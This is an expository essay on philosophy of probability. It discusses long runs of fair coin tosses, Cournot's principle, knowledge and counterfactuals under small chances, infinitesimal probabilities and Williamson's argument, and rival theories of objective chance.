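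Many philosophers and mathematicians nevertheless regard the lottery paradox as decisive against Cournot's principle. The statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, replies that we should predict very probable events rather than treat them as certain, and should predict only a few that are simple to specify. Nobody can make a separate prediction for each of billions of lottery tickets. This answers the paradox, but a prediction can turn out false, so Shafer's version of the principle gives no reason to lower a credence to zero.

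### Ignoring small chances in decisions

A more modest rule applies to plans instead of beliefs. In an old French lottery, officials drew five numbers from 90, which allows 43,949,268 different results. Shafer reports that the government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five. It could leave a winner out of its plans without holding a false belief about the chance of one.

The best argument for such a rule is that planning has costs. A 1-in-44-million chance of losing $10 million amounts to an average loss of about 23 cents, less than the cost of a minute of an official's time. The calculated chance also leaves out rigging, which may well be more likely than a lucky guess. An official who wants to prevent a large loss should probably spend the time inspecting the equipment instead.

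The rule needs limits, though. If a million people each chose five numbers at random, the chance that at least one of them guessed right would be about 2.2% per draw and about 50% over thirty draws. The government would have to consider the chance over the whole life of the lottery, rather than for each ticket. It would also have to consider the size of the prize, because a large enough loss is worth planning for even if it is very unlikely.

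With these limits, the rule is a shortcut for weighing every possible loss by its chance. Someone with unlimited time could do the full calculation and would usually reach the same decision. If the two disagree on something important, she should follow the calculation.

### Can you know that the run will not happen?

Credence comes in degrees, but people also talk about knowing things, and it sounds natural to say we know that 1,000 fair tosses won't all give the same result. In *Knowing Against the Odds*, Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne (2014) show that this claim has an odd consequence.

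Suppose someone lines up 1,000 fair coins and tosses them in order, stopping as soon as one lands heads. You know all this. In fact the second coin will land heads, so the tosser will never touch the other 998. Consider four claims about what you know before the first toss:

1. You know that the tosser will not reach coin 1,000, because that would take 999 tails in a row.
2. If you know that the tosser will not reach a certain coin, you know that the coin before it will not land tails, because tails would take the tosser to the next coin.
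3. If you know that a coin will not land tails, you know that the tosser will not reach it. The coin is fair, so there seems to be no other way to know.
4. You do not know that the tosser will not reach coin 1.

The claims are inconsistent. By claims 1 and 2, you know that coin 999 will not land tails. By claim 3, you then know that the tosser will not reach coin 999. Repeating these two steps for each earlier coin implies that you know the tosser will not toss coin 1, which is false because the tosser is about to toss it.

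A sceptic rejects claim 1, saying that you cannot know how such tosses will turn out. Dorr and colleagues answer that the same doubt would apply to most of what we think we know about the future. For example, you know that a certain leaf on a maple tree will have fallen by February. Suppose that in any given hour the leaf has a high chance of staying on the tree. Staying there until February would then take a long run of individually likely events, like a run of tails from coins biased towards tails. If you cannot rule out the run of tails, you cannot rule out that the leaf will still be there.

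They reject claim 3 instead, so they accept that the line contains a fair coin that you know will not land tails, even though, for all you know, the tosser will reach it. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the chance that the tosser gets that far is tiny, so the chance that this coin lands tails is even smaller. They keep a weaker principle: if the tosser will in fact toss a fair coin, then for all you know it will land tails. To keep it, they have to accept that you can know something without knowing that you know it.

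Bacon's *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance* also rejects scepticism. If a hacker makes a single wrong guess at your ten-digit password, Bacon says, you know that it failed, although only because a correct guess was so improbable. For 1,000 separate future tosses of fair coins, Bacon proposes that you can rule out only sequences that differ from the actual one in more than a certain number of places. If 999 coins are going to land heads and one tails, you can't know that they won't all land heads, because you would be right only by luck.

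Bacon's proposal makes some probabilities behave strangely. Suppose you can rule out every sequence that differs from the actual one in more than ten places. Then the probability that a particular coin will land heads, given everything you are in a position to know, is about 99% if it will land heads and about 1% if it won't. Bacon sees this as a problem for philosophers such as Timothy Williamson, who give such probabilities a central role. The Principal Principle doesn't directly forbid them, because knowledge about the future is inadmissible. But nobody could use them to place a bet without first knowing how the coin will land, which seems a good reason to keep matching our credences to the chances even if we can rule out those sequences.

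A similar problem arises for justified belief. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith asks whether you may believe that 100 fair coins won't all land heads. If you may, but may not believe that a particular mixed sequence won't occur, you treat equally probable sequences differently. Suppose a lottery assigns each ticket a sequence of 100 tosses, and you believe that there will be from 42 to 58 heads, which has a chance of over 90%. Your ticket has 59 heads and your friend's has 58. Your belief rules out your ticket but not your friend's, so you would have a reason to pay your friend to swap, although both tickets have the same chance of winning.

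Smith tentatively concludes that you are not justified in dismissing any sequence, including all heads, though you may believe that all heads is extremely improbable. But on this view, a thermometer reading might not justify any belief about the temperature, because random measurement errors behave much like coin tosses. *Coin trials* outlines a theory that keeps the counterpart of claim 3 for justified belief while allowing many justified beliefs about the future.

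### Would the coin have landed heads every time?

A similar puzzle arises for tosses that never take place. Suppose Anna puts a fair coin away without tossing it. It seems true that if she had tossed it 1,000 times, it would not have landed heads every time. But it also seems true that it might have landed heads every time. On Lewis's account of such statements, these two claims contradict each other.

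The philosopher Alan Hájek rejects the first statement. He holds that if there would have been any chance of a different result, it is false that the result would have occurred. Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, sets out one of Hájek's arguments, which uses a coin with a 99.99% chance of heads. If small chances of failure do not matter, it is true that if we tossed the coin 100 million times, it would land heads on the first toss. The same is true of every later toss. Together, these statements imply that it would land heads all 100 million times, although the chance of this is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴³.

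Hájek also thinks it is false that a plate would break if you dropped it, because modern physics leaves a tiny chance that it would survive. He suggests saying instead that it would *almost certainly* break.

Boylan replies that the same reasoning would leave us without ordinary knowledge of the future. Suppose you see someone drop a plate, and you know that it will smash but not which hand dropped it. Then you also know that either the left hand didn't drop the plate or it will smash. Since you can't rule out the left hand, you seem to know that if the left hand dropped the plate, it will smash. But if any chance of another result makes such a statement false, you can't know it, so you didn't know that the plate would smash.

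Boylan concludes that many ordinary "would" statements are true and that we know them. He suggests that a full solution probably requires the standards for knowledge to vary with context. We can ignore the tiny chance that a dropped plate survives when we are talking about dropping plates. But when the subject is the chances of extreme runs, it is more accurate to say that such a run "almost certainly would not have" happened, which is also the most that the Principal Principle supports.

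### What a run shows about the coin

After a long run, we can ask what to infer from it about the coin. Suppose one in every thousand coins in a bag has two heads and the rest are fair. Ben draws a coin at random and watches Anna toss it n times. It lands heads every time.

The Principal Principle fixes both likelihoods in Bayes's theorem, at (1/2)ⁿ for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one. Ben's new credence that the coin has two heads is therefore

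C(two-headed | n heads) = 0.001 / [0.001 + 0.999 × (1/2)ⁿ].

| Heads in a row | Credence that the coin has two heads | Credence that the next toss lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 75.3% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin has two heads. The odds start at 1 to 999, so ten heads bring them to 1,024 to 999, or roughly even. A single tail would reduce his credence in a two-headed coin to zero.

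Someone who trusted the coin more at the start would need a longer run to become suspicious. If only one coin in a billion had two heads, Ben would need 30 heads in a row to be about 52% confident that his coin was one of them, and 40 to be 99.9% confident.

Someone who is certain that the coin is fair will never change her mind, because her initial credence in a two-headed coin is zero, and it stays zero when Bayes's theorem multiplies it. After twenty heads, her credence in heads on the next toss is still 1/2, while Ben's is 99.95%. Both have followed the Principal Principle, and they differ only in their initial credences. Lewis thought it unreasonable to begin with such certainty, since it would mean refusing to believe some propositions whatever the evidence.

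### Why all heads is surprising

Twenty heads and HTTHTHHHTTHTHTTHHTHT are equally improbable results of tossing a fair coin, but only the run of heads would make most people suspicious, because it has a simple alternative explanation. A two-headed coin makes twenty heads certain, and Ben had a credence of 1 in 1,000 that he had drawn one.

Someone could also have rigged the tosses to produce the mixed sequence. Suppose Ben starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that someone has rigged the tosses to give *some* particular sequence, and divides it equally among all 1,048,576 possible sequences because he has no idea which one. If the mixed sequence appears, his credence that the tosses were rigged stays at exactly 1 in 1,000. Rigging for that sequence would have made it certain, but he had hardly any credence in that particular plan beforehand.

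The difference also appears in betting, which Shafer recommends as a way to test probabilities. If you start with $1 and bet everything on heads at even odds on every toss, you have $1,048,576 after twenty heads, which is a strong reason to doubt that the odds were fair. A strategy that makes the same profit from the mixed sequence has to specify a separate bet for each toss, and nobody would think of it in advance without inside information.

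Smith objects that whether a sequence looks remarkable depends on how we describe it. If each of 100 coins had a yellow dot on one side, on heads for some coins and tails for the others, one ordinary-looking mixture of heads and tails would show all 100 dots. Bacon imagines blank metal discs, for which no sequence would stand out. Smith has argued elsewhere that a long run of heads should not surprise us.

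If we are certain that the coins are fair, Smith seems right, because a run of heads then needs no more explanation than any other sequence. But we are rarely certain, so someone who sees 100 yellow dots should wonder whether the dots are heavy or the tosser was aiming for them. The description of a result matters when it suggests how the result could have been produced. Dots painted on at random after the coins landed would not be evidence about the tosses.

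How much we can learn from a run also depends on how we came to see it. AskPhilosophers discusses a television programme in which the British illusionist Derren Brown tossed ten heads in a row. He had tossed coins all day until it happened. A fair coin takes 2,046 tosses on average to land heads ten times in a row, which is less than six hours at one toss every ten seconds. Viewers who knew how he did it would learn almost nothing about the coin, since he would eventually have got ten heads in a row even if it was fair.

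### When luck misleads

Ben can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose a billion people each draw a coin from a bag like his and toss it twenty times. About a million of them have two-headed coins and get twenty heads. Of the 999 million with fair coins, about 953 also get twenty heads. Everyone who gets twenty heads should be 99.9% confident that their coin has two heads, and about 953 of them are wrong.

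Those 953 people reasoned correctly from the same evidence as the million who are right. If everyone who saw twenty heads refused to conclude that their coin was two-headed, 953 people would avoid an error and a million would miss the truth. A fair coin produces this misleading evidence only once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, and twenty heads raise the odds that a coin is two-headed by the same factor. Each additional head doubles those odds and halves the chance that a fair coin would produce the run.

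Bacon holds that the 953 do not know that their coins have two heads, since the coins don't, but that the others can still know that theirs do. Dorr and colleagues point out a difficulty about when the others come to know this. There must be a first head after which someone with a two-headed coin knows that it is not fair. Just before that toss, for all she knows, the coin is fair and about to land heads. Yet when it lands heads, she concludes that it is not fair.

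Credences avoid this difficulty because the odds double with each head, and no single toss has to decide the question. With credences, Ben can also discover his mistake if he keeps tossing. If his coin is fair, the chance of at least one tail in the next ten tosses is 1,023 in 1,024, and one tail would show that the coin does not have two heads.

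## Infinite runs and events of probability zero

Any finite run of heads from a fair coin has a positive chance. But suppose someone tosses the coin forever. It seems that every toss could land heads, yet standard probability theory gives this a probability of exactly zero.

### Why endless heads has probability zero

If every toss lands heads, the first ten do, so the probability of endless heads is at most 1/1,024. The first hundred tosses also land heads, so it is at most about 8 in 10³¹. In general, it is at most (1/2)ⁿ for every whole number n. No positive real number is small enough to satisfy all these limits, and probabilities are never negative, so the probability must be zero.

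The same reasoning applies to every other infinite sequence of heads and tails, since its first n tosses are as improbable as n heads in a row. Every sequence therefore has probability zero, although one of them has to occur.

With twenty tosses, this would be a contradiction, because the probabilities of all the possible sequences have to add up to 1. Kolmogorov's theory extends the addition rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive propositions, so the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. This is called countable additivity. But no list contains every infinite sequence of tosses. Given any list, we can construct a sequence not on it by making its first toss differ from the first toss of the first sequence, its second toss differ from the second toss of the second sequence, and so on. The rule therefore does not require the probabilities of all the infinite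 sequences to add up to 1.

### Zero probability without impossibility

A reader of AskPhilosophers asked how to distinguish zero-probability events that can happen from those that cannot. Daniel Velleman's answer starts from the sample space, the set of all possible outcomes. For an infinite series of coin tosses, the sample space contains every infinite sequence of heads and tails, and an event is a set of such sequences. The event that every toss lands heads contains one sequence. An impossible event, such as the first toss landing both heads and tails, is the empty set. Both events have probability zero, but only the first contains a possible outcome.

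Similarly, an event with probability 1 can fail to happen. The probability that endless tossing produces at least one tail is 1, but the sequence of endless heads contains none. Mathematicians say that an event with probability 1 happens "almost surely". By the strong law of large numbers, the frequency of heads in endless tossing almost surely approaches one half. Endless heads is an exception, and so is the sequence that repeats HHT forever, in which the frequency approaches two thirds.

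### Every finite run appears, almost surely

If a fair coin is tossed forever, any finite run of heads, however long, will almost surely appear. For a run of twenty, we can divide the tosses into blocks of twenty. Each block has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being all heads. The chance that none of the first ten million blocks is all heads is less than 1 in 10,000, and it approaches zero as we add more blocks. The probability that a run of twenty heads never appears is therefore zero.

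Dividing the tosses into blocks of a million gives the same result for a million heads in a row, and the same reasoning works for any other finite sequence of heads and tails. All the finite sequences can be put in one infinite list, so by countable additivity the probability that at least one of them never occurs is zero.

If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability of a run of heads that never ends is zero. Such a run would have to start at toss 1, toss 2, or some later toss. The probability is zero for each starting point, and adding up this list of zeros gives zero. The coin almost surely produces runs of heads longer than any number we name, but every one of them almost surely ends.

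### A conflict between two of Lewis's requirements

If Ben knows that the chance of endless heads is zero, the Principal Principle requires him to have zero credence in it. But Lewis also required reasonable initial credences to be regular, meaning that only the impossible proposition gets zero credence. If endless heads is possible, Ben cannot satisfy both requirements.

Giving up regularity causes trouble with learning. Suppose Ben learns that every toss after the first landed heads. His credence that the first toss landed heads should still be 1/2, because the tosses are independent. But this evidence had probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero.

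Events of probability zero also cause a problem for decisions. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2016), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, describe a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, where each ticket has probability zero of winning. By the usual calculation, a ticket is worth nothing however large the prize, so you should not care whether you have one. They think this is wrong, since you can win only if you have a ticket.

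### Infinitesimal chances

Lewis's solution was to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed how to add infinitesimals to the real numbers without contradiction. The enlarged system, called the hyperreal numbers, follows the same rules of algebra as the reals. "Zero chance is no chance," Lewis wrote, "and nothing with zero chance ever happens." But he thought an infinitesimal chance was still some chance. If endless heads has an infinitesimal chance ε, Ben's credence should also be ε. This credence satisfies both the Principal Principle and regularity.

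Infinitesimal probabilities can be assigned in more than one way. *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang* (2014) treats endless tossing as a series of N tosses, where N is an infinite whole number in Robinson's system. A run of N heads then has the infinitesimal probability (1/2)ᴺ. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) keeps one toss for each ordinary whole number and gives every infinite sequence the same infinitesimal probability.

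Either method solves Ben's problem with learning. Only the sequences HHHH… and THHH… are compatible with heads on every toss after the first. Each has probability ε, so the probability that the first toss landed heads is ε/(2ε), or 1/2.

Each time the coin lands heads, Ben's credence that it will land heads forever doubles. After twenty heads it is 1,048,576 × ε, which is still infinitesimal. As long as he is certain that the coin is fair, his credence will remain infinitesimal after any finite run of heads. Wenmackers (2024), in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, calls an outcome with an infinitesimal probability a "remote possibility".

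### Williamson's argument

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that endless heads has probability zero even if we allow infinitesimals. Consider two events in the endless series of tosses:

- **All:** every toss lands heads.
- **Rest:** every toss after the first lands heads.

The argument goes as follows:

1. All happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and Rest happens.
2. The first toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads and is independent of the others, so P(All) = 1/2 × P(Rest).
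3. All and Rest are alike in every relevant way. Each consists of endless heads from the same coin at one-second intervals, and Rest merely starts a second later. So P(All) = P(Rest).
4. It follows that P(All) = 1/2 × P(All), and the only number equal to half of itself is zero.

Infinitesimals do not help, because they follow the same rules of algebra. If All has probability ε, step 2 gives Rest a probability of 2ε and step 3 gives it ε.

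Williamson supported step 3 by imagining a second coin, an argument Howson (2019) discusses in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*. This coin is exactly like the original, but its first toss takes place at the same time as the original coin's second toss. The chance that a coin lands heads forever should not depend on when the tossing starts, so the new coin's chance of endless heads equals P(All). But the new coin's tosses also happen at the same times as the tosses in Rest, and the two sequences do not differ in any relevant way, so this chance also equals P(Rest).

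Williamson also gave a version of the argument that only compares how probable events are, without assigning them numbers. Rest happens if All happens, or if the first toss lands tails and every later toss lands heads. If Rest is no more probable than All, the sequence that starts with a tail adds nothing, so it must be no more probable than an impossible event, even though it could happen. Switching from numbers to comparisons therefore does not save regularity.

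### Are the two events alike?

The main replies reject step 3. Ruth Weintraub objected in 2008 that the tosses in Rest are only some of the tosses in All. On this view, All and Rest differ as wholes even though their individual tosses match, and this difference can explain why Rest is more probable.

This reply is less convincing when there are two coins, because the new coin's tosses are not among the original coin's. One could still say that the new coin's tosses cover only part of the time that the original coin's do. But suppose the new coin is more than a light-second away and starts half a second after the original. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether it starts before the original coin's first toss or after its second, so there is no observer-independent fact about which series covers more time. Yet if Rest is twice as probable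 as All, the probability that the new coin always lands heads must differ from the probability of either Rest or All, or both.

Howson objects that All and Rest are not alike because All contains one sequence and Rest contains two (HHHH… and THHH…). Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, answers that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them in a mathematical model. Each toss in All corresponds to the next toss in Rest, and the first toss is not part of Rest. We could also divide winning the lottery into winning and having tuna for lunch, and winning without having tuna, but lunch has nothing to do with the lottery. Parker seems right, since we can split any event in two by adding an irrelevant detail.

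Howson also argues that mathematicians had in effect refuted Williamson before he published. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg showed that every point on a line segment can consistently have the same infinitesimal probability. Infinite sequences of tosses can represent these points, so every sequence can have the same infinitesimal probability without contradiction. But this assignment makes Rest twice as probable as All, so it shows only that we can consistently reject step 3, not that step 3 is false.

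Howson acknowledges that rejecting step 3 has a drawback. In the standard theory, moving an event one toss later never changes its probability, but with infinitesimals it sometimes does. Howson considers an infinitesimal discrepancy an acceptable margin of error. *A Better Way of Framing Williamson's Coin-Tossing Argument* (2022) restates the argument in terms of these one-toss shifts and maintains that it still fails.

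But the difference between zero and an infinitesimal also falls within that margin of error. If such differences do not matter, there seems to be little reason to introduce infinitesimals. This would probably not trouble Howson, who finds few good arguments for regularity and dismisses Lewis's remark about zero chance as "simply bluster".

Benci and colleagues think Williamson confuses two ways of applying a mathematical model. All has probability ε if we start counting at the first toss, and Rest has probability ε if we start at the second. But when we apply the model the same way to both events, Rest has probability 2ε. Parker replies that Williamson made no such mistake, because he claimed that any accurate model must give the two events the same probability, since they are physically alike.

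Parker supports this claim with two premises:

- The laws of physics are the same at all times and places.
- The chance of an event depends only on the laws and on the local circumstances, not on the particular time or place.

Together these imply that events differing only in when or where they happen have the same chance. Thomas Hofweber, who defends infinitesimal chances, rejects the second premise. The chance that a coin lands heads forever from noon could then depend on whether anyone had tossed it before noon, even though the tosses are independent. Parker thinks preserving regularity does not justify accepting this.

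Benci and colleagues prefer not to assume that there is one correct model. The Principal Principle presupposes a single objective chance function at each moment, and they say this does not fit the spirit of their theory. Wenmackers likewise accepts that the infinitesimal depends on which toss we count as the first, and says this is an objection only if we assume that probabilities cannot depend on the model. But the Principal Principle requires us to match our credences to the chances, and chances in Lewis's sense do not depend on where we start counting. This defence therefore seems to keep infinitesimals by giving up the kind of chance Lewis wanted them for.

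### Questioning the example

Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, object to Williamson's setup, arguing that the physical idea of a vast number of tosses does not determine which mathematical model to use. Williamson assumes one toss for each ordinary whole number, so removing the first toss leaves a series just like the original. If we instead use N tosses, where N is one of Robinson's infinite numbers, removing a toss leaves N − 1, and we should expect the probabilities to differ. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) concludes that the choice of model determines the result in advance.

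This may be a good reason to use infinitesimals when modelling very long series of real tosses. But Williamson's series, unlike a series of N tosses, has no last toss. If such a series is possible, regularity has to apply to it too.

Parker also discusses an argument that does not involve endless time. Suppose a dart thrown at a disc picks out a random point on its edge. In an infinite sequence of points on the edge, each one radian (about 57°) further round than the last, no two points coincide, because a full circle is 2π radians and π is irrational.

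Let S be the set of all the marked points, and let S′ be the same set without the starting point. Rotating S by one radian gives S′. If the throw favours no direction, the two sets are equally probable. But S consists of S′ and the starting point, so the starting point must have probability zero.

A defender of regularity has to deny that any throw could be perfectly symmetrical. Parker grants that no known physical principle guarantees such a throw is possible, but thinks we need a better reason than regularity to rule it out.

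Weintraub's reply does not work here, even though S′ is part of S. We can divide the circle into seven equal arcs, each a little shorter than a radian, so the marked points in any one arc do not overlap with their copy rotated by one radian. If S is more probable than S′, the marked points in at least one arc must differ in probability from their rotated copy. These two sets have the same shape and no points in common, so we cannot explain the difference by saying that one is part of the other.

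### Which infinitesimal?

There are infinitely many infinitesimals, and no experiment could determine whether the chance of endless heads is ε, 2ε or ε². The usual constructions of infinitesimals rely on an ultrafilter, which is roughly a complete set of decisions about which sets of whole numbers count as large. *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries* discusses this problem for a lottery over the whole numbers, where different ultrafilters give probabilities that differ by infinitesimal amounts. The mathematician and philosopher Alexander Pruss objects that infinitesimal probabilities contain more information than any plausible constraints on them could determine.

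Bottazzi and Katz reply that the standard approach has the same problem. They show that the usual assumptions about an idealized spinner, which can stop at any point on a circle, do not determine a unique model of it, with or without infinitesimals. This seems a fair answer for spinners, but it is less helpful for coins, because in the standard theory fairness and independence imply that endless heads has probability zero.

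Comparisons between infinitesimals can be less arbitrary than the values themselves. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), starting one toss later doubles the probability of endless heads, and tossing twice as fast squares it. The exact infinitesimal often cancels out of such comparisons, as it did when we divided ε by 2ε. But the Principal Principle requires Ben's credence to equal the chance, and experiments on the coin can't reveal which infinitesimal that is.

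We may not need infinitesimals to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Parker reports Kenny Easwaran's view that the sets of outcomes already contain the information that infinitesimals are supposed to add. For example, Rest includes All and one more sequence, even if both events have probability zero. Wenmackers agrees that we could use ordinary probabilities and check separately whether an event contains any outcomes.

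### Conditional probability without infinitesimals

Another approach treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. A Popper function, named after Karl Popper, gives a probability to each event conditional on any other, including events of probability zero. All its values are ordinary real numbers.

A Popper function can assign All probability zero and still assign it probability 1/2 given Rest. If Ben's credences work this way, he can start with zero credence in endless heads and raise it to 1/2 when he learns that every toss after the first landed heads. Having zero credence in something then no longer means refusing to believe it whatever the evidence, so Lewis's main reason for requiring regularity is much weaker. Ben can then match a chance of zero with a credence of zero.

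This approach is also consistent with Williamson's conclusion, because All and Rest both have probability zero and step 3 is true. Given Rest, All has probability 1/2 and Rest has probability 1, as they should, because only the first toss is still in doubt.

A drawback of Popper functions is that Ben's unconditional credence in endless heads is still the same as his credence in a contradiction, so the usual calculation makes a ticket that pays only for endless heads worth nothing. He could prefer having the ticket to not having it, because it would pay if all the tosses landed heads, but this requires an extra rule for breaking ties.

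The two approaches are mathematically close. Benci and colleagues report a proof that every Popper function has a counterpart in their theory whose values differ from it by at most an infinitesimal, and vice versa. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020) examines when these and other alternatives to standard probability can respect symmetries, and finds that regular infinitesimal probabilities and regular rankings of events can do so under exactly the same conditions. Pruss, whom Bottazzi and Katz quote, thinks that all the alternatives give up some symmetries in ways that seem ad hoc, and that it may be better to keep standard probabilities and do without regularity.

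If we do, the chance of endless heads is zero and our credence should be zero too, but neither makes the sequence impossible. Whether it could happen depends on what the laws of nature allow, and some proposed laws would forbid it.

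## What makes a statement about chance true

Philosophers disagree about what in the world makes it true that a coin has a particular chance of landing heads, or a radium atom a particular chance of decaying. The philosopher Elliott Sober would treat chance as a theoretical concept that scientists can use without defining it. Hoefer (2007) replies in *The Third Way on Objective Probability* that people who use chances to explain and predict events should say what makes one value correct and another wrong.

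A good account of what makes a statement about chance true should explain why someone who knows the chance of an outcome should have a matching credence. It should also allow for runs in which the frequency of an outcome is far from its chance, since a fair coin has a positive chance of landing heads any finite number of times in a row. The main accounts tend to do better on one of these tests than on the other.

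### Actual frequencies

According to actual frequentism, the chance of heads is the share of all tosses, past and future, that land heads. This makes it fairly clear why chance should guide belief. If all you know about a toss is that it was picked from a record in which 60% of the tosses landed heads, a credence of 60% in heads seems right. Hoefer thinks philosophers usually exaggerate the defects of this view.

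In a 1994 article, Lewis objected that some frequencies are based on too few cases. Suppose a radioactive element is so hard to make that only two atoms of it ever exist, and one decays sooner than the other. Exactly half of its atoms decay within the shorter time, but we can infer almost nothing about the element's half-life from this. Another element might be so hard to make that no atom of it ever exists. Its frequency of decay would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, though physics might still imply a definite half-life.

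Frequencies also cannot have every value that chances can. The frequency in a finite number of trials is a ratio of whole numbers, but some chances in quantum mechanics are irrational. For example, if an electron's spin is definitely "up" along one direction, a measurement at 45° to that direction has a chance of (2 + √2)/4, or about 85.4%, of giving "up". If chances were frequencies, even a chance of 1/2 for heads would be impossible for a coin tossed an odd number of times.

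A frequentist must also decide which trials to count. Anna's coin might land heads in 52% of its tosses, while coins of the same type land heads in 50% of theirs. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Actual frequentism allows a run of twenty heads if other tosses balance it, but the frequency across all tosses can never differ from the chance. Suppose there are exactly 1,000 tosses and the chance of heads is 1/2. If the first 500 land heads, the rest must all land tails, so the gambler's fallacy would be good reasoning. Lewis's argument that the frequency has some chance of differing from the chance is therefore a serious objection to this view.

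### Frequencies in an imaginary series

According to hypothetical frequentism, the chance of heads is the frequency that the coin would approach if someone tossed it forever. This avoids the problem of small numbers, and because the frequency is a limit, it can be an irrational number. But as Lewis pointed out, no single sequence is the one that would result.

Suppose that Anna never tosses her coin. Nothing about the coin or its surroundings determines how the first imaginary toss, or any later one, would land. A frequentist could answer that all the sequences that might result have the same limiting frequency of heads. But endless heads might result too, and so might a sequence with no limiting frequency. If the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, doubling each time, the frequency of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Excluding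 such sequences because they have probability zero would mean using probability to define probability.

Hájek published fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism and thought many of them might be fatal on their own, according to *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (2022). One is that the limiting frequency of heads depends on the order of the tosses. If an endless series contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, we can rearrange the same results as HHT repeated forever, which makes the limit 2/3. Tosses of one coin have a natural order in time, but tosses of many coins in different places may not.

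Hájek also objected that the imaginary series is too bizarre to tell us about real coins. Hoefer similarly points out that a real coin would eventually fall apart, and that repairing it forever would require an infinite supply of metal and a universe that never ran down. He suggests that people who talk about endless tossing mean a very long series, in which the frequency of heads would be *very near* 1/2. This is more plausible, but it is no longer a definition, because a very long series could also turn out differently.

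Any finite run of tosses is compatible with any limiting frequency, since later tosses can always outweigh it. Hypothetical frequentism therefore allows a fair coin to land heads a million times in a row, though not forever. But for the same reason, the limit alone implies nothing about the next toss or the next million, so it is unclear why the limit should guide our beliefs about those tosses.

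### Propensities and primitive chances

Propensity theorists such as Popper and Mellor think chance is a real feature of a coin or its surroundings, not a summary of results. Others posit a special relation between properties, such as the properties of being a radium atom and decaying within a year, or treat chances as a basic part of the laws of nature. On all these views, two worlds could contain exactly the same events but have different chances. In one, a fair coin lands heads a thousand times by luck, and in the other, the coin is biased and lands the same way.

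Extreme runs are therefore no problem for these views. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, notes that propensities are logically compatible with any history, which lets them satisfy the Principal Principle without contradiction. But Loewer thinks this compatibility also makes propensities suspect, because it is hard to see why something so independent of events should guide our beliefs about those events.

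Lewis made the same complaint in 1994. "Be my guest," he wrote, "posit all the primitive unHumean whatnots you like," but he added that nobody should call such a thing chance without showing how knowledge of it could constrain rational credence. If you learn that two properties stand in some relation N, calling N "a chance of 50%" does not explain why you should be 50% confident that the properties will occur together.

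Hoefer adds that we could not learn about propensities without arguing in a circle. Suppose about half of a coin's recorded tosses land heads, and we want to infer that its propensity for heads is about 1/2. A fair coin can produce any record, so we can only say that a misleading record has a low propensity to occur. This helps only if we already assume that things with a low propensity rarely happen.

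*Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance* (Khawaja 2022) gives perhaps the best answer to Lewis. The answer starts from the idea, familiar in theories of knowledge, that we should form beliefs by reliable methods, ones with a high chance of producing mostly true beliefs. Suppose that Anna will toss a fair coin 1,000 times, and that Ben knows it is fair but has a credence of 70% in heads on each toss.

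1. If Ben treats the tosses as independent, the law of large numbers applies to his credences. He must be more than 99.9% confident that between 65% and 75% of the tosses will land heads.
2. Someone who is this confident of something should believe it outright, so Ben should believe that the frequency will be in this range.
3. The law of large numbers also applies to the chances. The chance that the frequency will be in this range is less than 1 in 10¹⁹, so Ben's belief is almost certain to be false.
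4. If Ben's credence were 50%, he would instead believe that the frequency will be close to 50%, which has a very high chance of being true.

Matching credences to chances is therefore the more reliable method. But the argument assumes that a high chance of success is a good reason to use a method, which is close to what Lewis wanted explained. If we do not already see why a propensity should matter to belief, we may not see why a method's propensity to produce true beliefs should matter either.

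Khawaja acknowledges that the argument may look circular, but replies that Humeans need a similar assumption. Nobody has seen the whole of history, so even if chances are patterns in history, our evidence about them can mislead us. Humeans can say only that our methods of estimating the chances are *likely* to succeed. Hall suggests that believers in primitive chance may have to accept the Principal Principle as a basic rule of rationality, but denies in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* that they are worse placed than Humeans to explain it. This is a fair response, since every theory of rationality has to take some rules as basic, but it leaves them with an extra feature of the world and an extra rule for responding to it.

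### De Finetti's denial of chance

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected the search for an objective basis for chance. "Probability does not exist," he wrote, meaning that probabilities are only people's degrees of belief. He still had to explain why people who seem to be investigating an unknown chance are reasoning sensibly.

His explanation uses exchangeability. A person's credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable if she gives the same credence to sequences that differ only in order, such as HHT, HTH and THH. De Finetti proved that if her credences are exchangeable for an endless series, they match those of someone who thinks the tosses are independent and have a fixed but unknown chance of heads. She can therefore learn from frequencies in the usual way without believing in chance. For example, if her credences match those of someone who considers every possible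 bias equally likely, her credence in another head after twenty in a row is 21/22.

On this view, credences do not have to match anything objective, so Lewis's challenge does not arise. But there is also no objective reason to give a long run any particular credence. The person in the example starts with a credence of 1/21 in twenty heads, while someone who treats the coin as fair has a credence of 1/1,048,576. De Finetti could not say that either of them is wrong about the coin.

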